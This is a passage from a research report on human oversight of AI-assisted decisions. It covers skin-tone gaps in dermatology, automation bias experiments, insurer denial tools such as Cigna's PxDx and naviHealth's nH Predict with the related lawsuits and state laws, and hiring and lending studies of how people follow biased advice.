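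Better training might help. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Those who said their training on dark skin had been sufficient seemed to diagnose it somewhat more accurately than those who said it had not, though this difference could be chance. Primary-care physicians were also 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist, so some apparently knew the limits of their knowledge. Where a dermatologist is available, those referrals could correct part of the gap.

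### Few physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis

The same experiment also suggests that doctors don't simply follow the machine. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of observations. The accuracy of their leading diagnoses on those images fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant.

The 2% figure slightly overstates physicians' resistance, because most of them had no correct diagnosis to abandon. If the primary-care physicians were about as accurate on these images as on the others, a fall of 1.2 points means they lost roughly 9% of their correct leading diagnoses. For dermatologists, the loss would be about 4%. Both losses are still far smaller than those in the mammography experiments.

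The study design probably encouraged physicians to judge independently. They had to commit to their own diagnoses first, and the instructions warned that the model was not perfectly accurate. They also learned the right answer after every image, so they could work out how far to trust the model's suggestions. Clinics seldom provide feedback that quickly. Primary-care physicians evidently noticed which version of the model was more reliable. When Groh and colleagues compared images on which the two versions gave the same answer, these physicians changed their list of diagnoses in 61% of cases with the improved version and 54% with the ordinary one.

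The screen's layout also affected how often physicians followed the model. One button let them make its suggestion their leading diagnosis, and moving that button from the top of the list to the bottom reduced its use by nine points. Because the model was often right, making its advice less convenient to follow also made leading diagnoses less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care physicians.

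### Other studies of physicians and dark skin

Many other studies, but not all, have found the same gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of physicians and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Groh's experiment was the only one that tested help from AI.

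Whether doctors diagnose more accurately on lighter or darker skin can depend on the disease. Some studies found that doctors were better at recognizing tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's color, on darker skin, perhaps because the change is more obvious there. Familiarity may explain similar results for diseases more common in patients with darker skin, such as lupus. The skin type of the person making the diagnosis made no significant difference, so recruiting more diverse reviewers would not necessarily solve the problem.

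Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Thirteen of the studies used quizzes or vignettes, and only three measured misdiagnosis in real patients. Of these, two found more misdiagnosis on darker skin and one found no difference. Every study took place in North America or Europe. Without studies in countries where most patients have dark skin, it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from doctors' lack of exposure and how much from signs that are harder for anyone to see on dark skin. A training program could fix the lack of exposure, but it might not make the signs easier to see.

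### Where shared errors come from

When a doctor and a model tend to make the same mistakes, the doctor will catch fewer of the model's errors, even if fully willing to disagree with it. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients and a doctor would misdiagnose 40. If their errors are independent, the doctor would correctly diagnose about 12 of the 20 patients the model got wrong, and could correct those errors. If the doctor's 40 errors include all 20 of the model's, the doctor would catch none of them.

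Doctors and models often learn from the same pictures. Groh and colleagues say dark skin is underrepresented in textbooks, specialist training, research and the data used to train models. In their survey, 67% of primary-care physicians and 33% of dermatologists said they had not received enough training in diagnosing patients with dark skin. They trained their own model on 31,219 images from an existing dataset, textbooks, atlases and online searches. They chose diverse images, which probably helps explain why the model's accuracy was even across skin tones. The accuracy of other systems varies more. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a difference of 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin in a measure of diagnostic accuracy for SkinGPT-4, a language model for skin disease.

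Better pictures are hard to collect. Groh's team found too few pictures of Lyme disease on dark skin and had to take some from a dermatologist's teaching materials. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes that a dataset created to include more skin tones is still small compared with the large collections of X-rays. It also questions the Fitzpatrick scale, which Groh and many others use to sort skin into six types, because it was not designed as a general measure of skin tone. An audit that sorts patients badly could miss a gap between groups or misjudge its size.

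Labels are another shared source of error. A model learns to recognize eczema from pictures that a person, usually a clinician, has labeled as eczema. Many skin diseases have no laboratory test that can confirm the diagnosis. In Groh's experiment, three dermatologists checked the labels by looking at the pictures, which should catch careless mistakes but can't catch mistakes that dermatologists share. If they tend to mistake a disease on dark skin for something else, pictures of it may be mislabeled. The model will then repeat the mistake, the reviewer will agree with it, and the answer will be counted as correct in any audit that uses the same labels.

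Severity scores have a similar weakness because doctors commonly judge inflammation by redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer skin diagnosis, doctors therefore underdiagnose inflammatory diseases such as eczema, or score them as milder, in patients with darker skin. A model trained on those scores would learn the same underestimates, and a doctor who also looked for redness would find them reasonable.

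Sometimes an instrument misleads both the clinician and the model. A pulse oximeter, the clip that nurses put on a patient's finger, estimates the oxygen in the blood from light passing through the skin, and it can read too high on dark skin. If a patient's true oxygen level is 87% but the oximeter shows 92%, a model that recommends treatment for readings below 90% won't recommend it. A nurse who checks the monitor sees 92% and agrees. A blood sample from an artery would reveal the error, but the 92% reading gives nobody a reason to take one. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) cites research on COVID-19 patients that connects racial and ethnic discrepancies in oximeter readings with delays in recognizing who was eligible for treatment.

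More careful review would not help this patient, because the nurse has the same faulty number as the model. The reviewer needs a source of information that the model lacks, such as the blood sample, and a rule for when to use it even if everything appears fine.

### Learning the model's bias

Doctors and models can also come to share errors because the doctor learns from the model. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested this on 86 medical students with an invented disease called Lindsay syndrome. The students looked at squares filled with dark pink and light yellow cells that represented tissue samples. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. (The other version reversed the colors.)

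Half of the students classified 60 samples with advice from a supposed AI, and the other half worked alone. The advice was right for 50 samples, but it wrongly labelled as positive all ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark. Students with the advice misclassified 35% of those ten samples, compared with 1% for students without it. The task was easy, so this is a clear case of automation bias.

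Both groups then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The students who had used it still got 26% of the samples with 40% dark cells wrong, compared with 1% in the other group, so about three quarters of the extra errors remained without the advice. The students also seem to have learned a general rule from the AI. Its answers were consistent with calling a sample positive once 40% of its cells were dark, a rule that would make an evenly split sample positive too. Students who had used the AI classified 76% of evenly split samples as positive, compared with 39% in the other group, although neither group had seen such samples with advice.

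Accurate advice also had a lasting effect. On the other samples, the students who had used the AI made slightly fewer errors than the control group, both while they received advice and afterward. The benefit was small because the control group already made few errors on those samples.

The experiment used colored squares, and the AI's errors did not concern any group of patients, so it is only indirect evidence about discrimination. The students were about 20 years old and had no experience of the disease, which was fictional. They also took the second test immediately. Vicente and colleagues say that future studies should wait before testing again, since a habit that lasts ten minutes matters much less than one that lasts for a career. Still, the result suggests that a student who learns dermatology with a model that underestimates eczema on dark skin might keep underestimating it in a hospital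 that has never used the model.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how such a bias might begin and grow. They showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

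The network exaggerated the bias because people's labels were noisy. If labels were random but came up "sad" 53% of the time, a model would match the most labels by always answering "sad". The network did this when the researchers trained it on random labels with that tilt. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same tilt, its bias stayed at 3%. This may matter for medicine, since doctors' labels could be least consistent for the patients they find hardest to diagnose. A small tendency to call those patients healthy might then become a large one in the model. The researchers did not test this on medical images.

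A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. They initially chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, that had risen to 61.4% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces. People absorbed the network's general tendency even though they judged first, which is a sensible protection against following a particular piece of advice. A hospital that records doctors' initial diagnoses as a baseline may therefore be measuring judgment that the model has already influenced.

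People who worked with other humans' answers showed no such drift. This was partly because the network's answers were more biased than the humans' answers, but the label also mattered. People became less biased when the researchers described the network as a human, and more biased when they described human answers as coming from AI.

Another experiment involved race and gender. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. After people viewed some of these pictures, the share of trials in which they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The size of the change is notable because people saw only three pictures at a time for a few seconds, much less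 exposure than a doctor gets from a system used every day. But their choices had no consequences for the people in the pictures.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but their experiments went through it only once. They did not train a second network on the answers of people biased by the first, so they did not show whether the bias keeps growing. They also did not test how long it lasts. The same process can improve judgment. When people estimated the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate.

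von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, found something similar with a more medical task. They asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People often neglect how rare a disease is, and an AI trained on too many dengue cases reinforced that mistake, whereas the results suggest that an AI trained on balanced data can reduce it. These were lay people, and doctors with experience of the diseases might be harder to influence in either direction.

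### Whether models and doctors have the same biases

The available comparisons suggest that models and doctors often have different biases. If their biases were identical, a reviewer would have little to correct. CheXzero, the chest X-ray model that Yang and colleagues tested, had larger gaps in underdiagnosis than radiologists did, even though it had learned from X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. The results were similar for a second model and for a second set of images, from Vietnam.

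The comparison has weaknesses. The human benchmark on the Stanford images came from only three radiologists. Other radiologists decided the correct answers, so a blind spot common to the profession would not count as an error and could make the humans look fairer than they are. The study also reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 images cannot justify. The calculation probably treated 1,000 resamples of the same images as new evidence. CheXzero also used one threshold for every patient, which may account for some of its gaps.

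Results from breast screening are more reassuring. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The study, which Google researchers led, counted cancers found up to 39 months later. The AI detected 54.1% of them and the first reader 43.7%, but the AI raised slightly more false alarms. The study found no notable differences between the AI and the reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* similarly found, using 306,839 British mammograms, that an AI as the second reader was no worse than using two humans, within the allowed margin, in every subgroup.

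Small subgroups are the main difficulty. In Kelly's study, the AI's cancer detection rate among women of mixed ethnicity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, and the result did not meet the study's standard for ruling out a meaningful disadvantage. But the study included only 1,132 such women. At its overall cancer rate, about 20 of them would have had cancer, so the 4.8-point gap amounts to about one woman.

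Both studies also test whether the AI does as well as humans within each group, which doesn't show whether it serves the groups equally. If radiologists found 50% of cancers in one group and 40% in another, an AI with the same two figures would pass. Such a test can show that replacing a human reader with the AI won't make things worse for a group, but it can't detect a bias that the two share.

There is some evidence that human readers and AI miss different cancers. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI, the new pairing found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found. A human and a machine can therefore complement each other better than two humans with similar training.

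This may make the machine's mistakes easier for a person to catch. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so they did not defer to it more than to a colleague. The AI's errors may have looked less familiar to them than a colleague's, or they may have been more suspicious when they knew they were checking a machine. But the AI was wrong more often than the human first readers, and the final decisions were less accurate when it read first.

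## Insurance doctors and the pressure to approve computer recommendations

The doctors in these experiments could disagree with a machine without risking their jobs, but reviewers who work for an insurer may not be able to. In US health insurance, Cigna's PxDx system and nH Predict, a tool used by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, show how an employer can make agreeing much easier than disagreeing. Both cases are evidence about deference, not about disparities between protected groups, because nobody seems to have published denial rates by race, sex or disability for either system. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and former employees, and both companies dispute it.

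### Cigna's batches of denials

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a rule-based system that does not learn from data. It compares claims with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a patient's test doesn't match the diagnosis, the system flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff who reviews claims.

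In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

One rejected claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test had just confirmed that he was deficient. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

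Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. A former executive doubted this explanation because Cigna had been paying these claims before. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Alan Muney, whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

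A doctor who signs every denial unread catches none of the list's errors, so they all remain after review. Muney would have a point if the list were always right, because opening the file would then change nothing.

Former Cigna doctors also said that the flagged claims did not show the patient's race or gender. Reviewers therefore could not use that information to treat patients differently, but they also could not notice if the list was rejecting one group's claims more often.

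### nH Predict and the discharge date

nH Predict is used for older people who leave hospital for a nursing home to recover. These patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the government's traditional Medicare. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated the tool for the health news site STAT, describe how it works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The tool then finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and predicts how long this one will stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted 17 days.

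According to internal documents, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to deny care, and that doctors make all adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

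According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators can approve a stay but cannot deny one. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. However, coordinators do use the tool to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The prediction could therefore influence when payment ends even if no doctor saw it, because an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying.

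In at least one case, a naviHealth medical director did cite the prediction when arguing that a patient no longer qualified. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she could not yet dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

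Some evidence also favors the tool. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study which found that nH Predict reduced post-hospital care by 13%, mostly by shortening long stays, without increasing deaths or readmissions. Some of the days it cut therefore probably had little medical value. But death and readmission rates would not count a patient who went home unable to climb the stairs, or a family that spent its savings on a nursing home.

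### What successful appeals show

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth claims that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials based on nH Predict, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, though people often repeat it as a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, says the complaint puts the share of denials that patients appealed at about 0.2%.

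At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% may not be specific to nH Predict, since Rogin reported the same figure on PBS for 49 million denials by US insurers in 2021. Across Medicare Advantage in 2023, Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, then at least 80% of that 12%, or about 9.6% of all denials, were wrong.

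The result of an appeal does not prove whether the first decision was right. A denial may be reversed because the patient sent new records, and a patient may lose an appeal but win later. Dolores Millam, whose broken leg could not bear weight, lost two appeals before a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay for her whole stay. Appeals also test the final decision, not the accuracy of the tool's prediction.

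A better method is to check a sample of all denials, appealed or not. Dinerstein cites a federal inspection of Medicare Advantage insurers, which found that 13% of the prior authorization requests they denied met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many insurers, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict either.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Neither case has reached trial. In the UnitedHealth case, which began in 2023, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make coverage decisions.

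In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about staff evaluations, pay and its internal AI Review Board (*Order*, 2026). The court did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage. It also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company made other changes besides software at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase how much the tool contributed.

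In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Georgetown Law lists four more scheduling orders from August and September, so these dates may have changed.

The Cigna case is also at an early stage. In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed, partly because Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 left only two named plaintiffs. Twelve days later,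 the two sides asked for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### Time, targets and the need to explain

Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

Cigna also had a financial reason to keep reviews fast. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the denials made financial sense only if doctors spent little or no time on them. Asking the doctors to be more careful would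 not have changed this incentive.

Staff at naviHealth were also short of time. One case manager, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A supervisor told staff that a physician who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of this complaint and that it trains its doctors to read all of a patient's documents.

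Performance targets can push a reviewer to follow the machine's recommendation even when there is enough time to review the case. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but the number of days patients need varies around its predictions with a standard deviation of six days. A case manager has 30 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. If every patient stayed as long as needed and no longer, the manager would still miss the 1% target about 44% of the time and the 3% target about 32% of the time by chance.

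Across thousands of patients, this variation would nearly cancel out, so the target makes more sense as the company-wide measure that naviHealth described. But Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said supervisors held her to it personally. She said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Cigna also measured its doctors, with a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

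Former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned attempts to keep a patient past the predicted discharge date, and asked whether staff who did it repeatedly needed retraining. Staff who followed the prediction did not face the same questions. A training document told case managers that if a nursing home said a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should explain that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

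Asking reviewers to explain overrides can be sensible, since a hospital might also want to know why a doctor overrode an accurate model. But if only overrides need a reason, a busy reviewer will save effort by agreeing, and wrong agreements will leave no explanation to check. Managers could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both agreements and overrides.

Lynch also said a supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Another former case manager said that after a patient won an appeal, NaviHealth immediately asked for new records and almost always issued another denial. The company said repeated denials can be legitimate, for example when a new wheelchair ramp makes it safe for a patient to go home.

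Some reviewers also lacked the authority to act on their judgment. NaviHealth's case managers saw or spoke to patients, but a physician could overrule their recommendations. In 2021, staff complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, even though the staff had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. Cigna's doctors had the authority to decide but did not see the patient's records. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough unless the clinician also has the knowledge, attention, authority and opportunity to intervene.

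### Liability for disagreeing with AI

Doctors who treat patients may also worry about how a disagreement with AI would look in court. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), asking 1,334 adults to act as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist being sued by a patient over a missed brain bleed or cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

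| What the AI found | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI detected it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were considerably more likely to blame a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. Making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist little protection, since the differences from the group without AI could easily be chance. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to about 50%.

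A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to accept the AI's alarms, including false ones. The study did not test cases where a radiologist rejects the AI's all-clear and orders an unnecessary biopsy, so it does not show that agreeing with the AI generally reduces liability. The jurors also answered individually after reading a short description, while a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates.

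These results are harder to apply to insurance doctors. The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits name the companies as defendants, not the doctors who signed the denials, so reviewers may have more reason to fear their managers than a lawsuit. In their *Lancet* Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose moving liability from treating clinicians to institutions.

### State laws on who may deny a claim

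Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials when ProPublica published its investigation. California regulations called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Maryland officials said that doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with their state's law. Several states have since passed laws aimed at software:

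- California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's clinical history and the treating provider's recommendation. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so a rule-based list does not escape it.
- Texas has barred insurers' reviewers since September 2025 from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.
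- Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually since July 2026. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

A law that only requires a doctor to make the decision would change little, because doctors already signed the denials at both companies. The newer requirements for individual review are stronger, and signing 50 unopened files in ten seconds would probably violate them. But they do not set a minimum time per case or stop an insurer from judging staff by how closely they follow a prediction. An insurer could formally comply and still keep most of the pressure on staff to follow the software. To detect this, a regulator would need to see how long each review took, how often each doctor disagreed with the software, and what targets the staff had.

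These state laws generally don't apply to nH Predict's use in Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs. Federal law also largely exempts employers' health plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the claims itself, as many large employers do. Medicare has had a similar rule since 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a patient's stay, but it can't end coverage on that basis alone, and a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

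Where the stronger state laws apply, they could work mainly by making denials more expensive. If Cigna had to pay a doctor a few hundred dollars to read the file each time it refused a $135 nerve test, it would cost less to pay for the test.

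## Hiring and lending: two experiments with different patterns of reliance

The insurance reviewers' managers wanted them to agree with the software. Participants in two experiments on hiring and lending faced no such pressure and could freely reject the computer's advice. In one experiment they mostly relied on their own judgment, and in the other they followed the advice almost completely. Both studies measured disparities between groups, by gender and nationality in Europe and by race in the United States, and included choices made without AI.

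### Recruiters and bankers who largely ignored the advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The team works mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, which published a longer account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

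The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the second, they decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points and the money grew to 300. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

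Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair one and a third a generic one. The AI put plus and minus signs beside each applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

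Participants followed both AIs to the same small extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is roughly what would happen if they followed the AI in one case out of ten and tossed a coin in the rest. They also rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had explained the difference.

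The professionals lost money by ignoring the AI. Without AI, they chose no better than at random, and having an AI did not improve their choices. Recruiters with the generic AI picked people who had solved 59.9 sums on average. Always following its advice would have raised that average to 64.8. Lenders would have raised their average repayment from 109.8 to 119.8 points in the same way. At the experiment's exchange rate, though, the lost earnings were only about €0.84 for a recruiter and €0.43 for a lender.

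The generic AI was also more profitable to follow than the fair one, which would have earned recruiters an average of 61.2 sums and lenders 114.9 points. A participant who cared only about money therefore had a reason to prefer the discriminatory AI. (The models had learned from these same 528 people, so their advantage might shrink with new applicants.)

Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they tended to favor women. According to the 2024 paper, that preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

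Advice that people rarely follow can have this effect. Suppose recruiters working alone choose the woman in 52% of pairs with one man and one woman, and the AI always recommends the man. If they follow it a tenth of the time and otherwise choose as before, they will choose the woman in 0.9 × 52% = 46.8% of pairs, which turns a gap of 4 percentage points in women's favor into a gap of 6.4 points in men's favor.

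Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. Some discrimination remains in this example too, but the AI alone would have chosen no women, so the recruiters removed more than nine tenths of its disparity. The real AI also graded age, education and other characteristics, so it must sometimes have recommended the woman. Still, participants followed it so rarely that they probably removed much of whatever disparity it had.

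The evidence on gender is less firm than the paper's summary suggests. The longer report by Gaudeul and colleagues says in one passage that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but in another it says only that the AI reduced the bias against men, and that its grades for gender were "only marginally influential". The reversal from bias against men to bias against women appears mainly among male participants. In both accounts, the generic AI hurt Italians.

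### Did participants override the AI to suit their own preferences?

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the pattern as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The label partly fits, because participants would have earned more by following the advice. But no group received the same advice from a human, so the experiment can't show that people discounted it because it came from a machine. They may not have tried very hard for less than a euro. The task was also unfamiliar, because recruiters rarely hire people to add up numbers. Nobody told participants how their choices had turned out, either.

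When they chose without AI, however, they did favor applicants with more education and better interviews. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed its recommendations, so asking recruiters would not tell an employer how much they defer to a system.

The 2024 paper's own test gives little support to its further claim of selective adherence. The paper says that participants overrode the fair AI to favor the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences.

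Before choosing, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Those who said they preferred women chose women more often, and those who said they preferred Italians chose Italians more often. If people used the AI selectively, their preferences should have affected their choices more with an AI than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues found no such difference.

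For example, suppose one recruiter chooses the woman in 45% of mixed pairs and another chooses her in 55%. If the generic AI lowers both figures by 5 points, to 40% and 50%, the recruiters still differ by 10 points, so their own preferences matter as much as before. If they follow the AI selectively, the first might fall to 37% while the second stays at 55%, and the gap grows to 18 points. The published results look like the first outcome. Participants kept their preferences when they had an AI, but the AI did not strengthen them.

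Some other results do hint at selective adherence. The generic AI, which favored men, seems to have influenced male participants more than female ones. The longer report contradicts itself on nationality, however. It says in one place that the AI's preference for Germans affected Italian participants more, and in another that it affected German participants more.

The same test addresses an argument made in 2023 by the economist T. A. Khan, that an unbiased AI can amplify discrimination by giving prejudiced people better information. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer will hire the woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. With an accurate AI, the employer learns that she is only 1 point better and hires the man. Without the AI, the employer has to guess, and might rate her at 8 and him at 5 and hire her.

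Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect and say that their result allays the concern. But the result may not be very reassuring, because an AI can make people discriminate more only if they use its output, and these participants hardly did.

The team also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They were generally positive about AI, but trusted it more to analyze data than to judge soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, says professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness.

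That attitude could matter more in a real company than in the experiment. If a bank has always been reluctant to lend to some group and its AI has learned the same pattern, a loan officer who wants to represent the bank has no reason to object. The interviews are weak evidence, though, because all 13 people were volunteers and only seven, all Italian, took part in the group discussions that followed.

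### Advice that fits a stereotype

The public-sector experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence more directly. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

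A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, gave the same result. Participants were also more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect was about the same whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

Selective adherence can produce discrimination even if the advice is fair and people follow it only moderately often. Suppose an algorithm marks 20% of teachers in each of two groups as weak, and a school acts on 60% of the warnings about minority teachers and 40% of the warnings about other teachers. The school then acts against 12% of minority teachers and 8% of other teachers. Neither an audit of the algorithm nor a check on whether staff follow it too often would reveal the problem.

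A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, people can stop adhering selectively, at least for a while. But the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

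### Resume screeners who copied the AI

In the American experiment, people hardly resisted. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 US adults through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies, and got usable data from 528. Many had hired or managed people, but they were not human resources professionals. Each received $8.65 regardless of their choices, and none knew that the study was about race.

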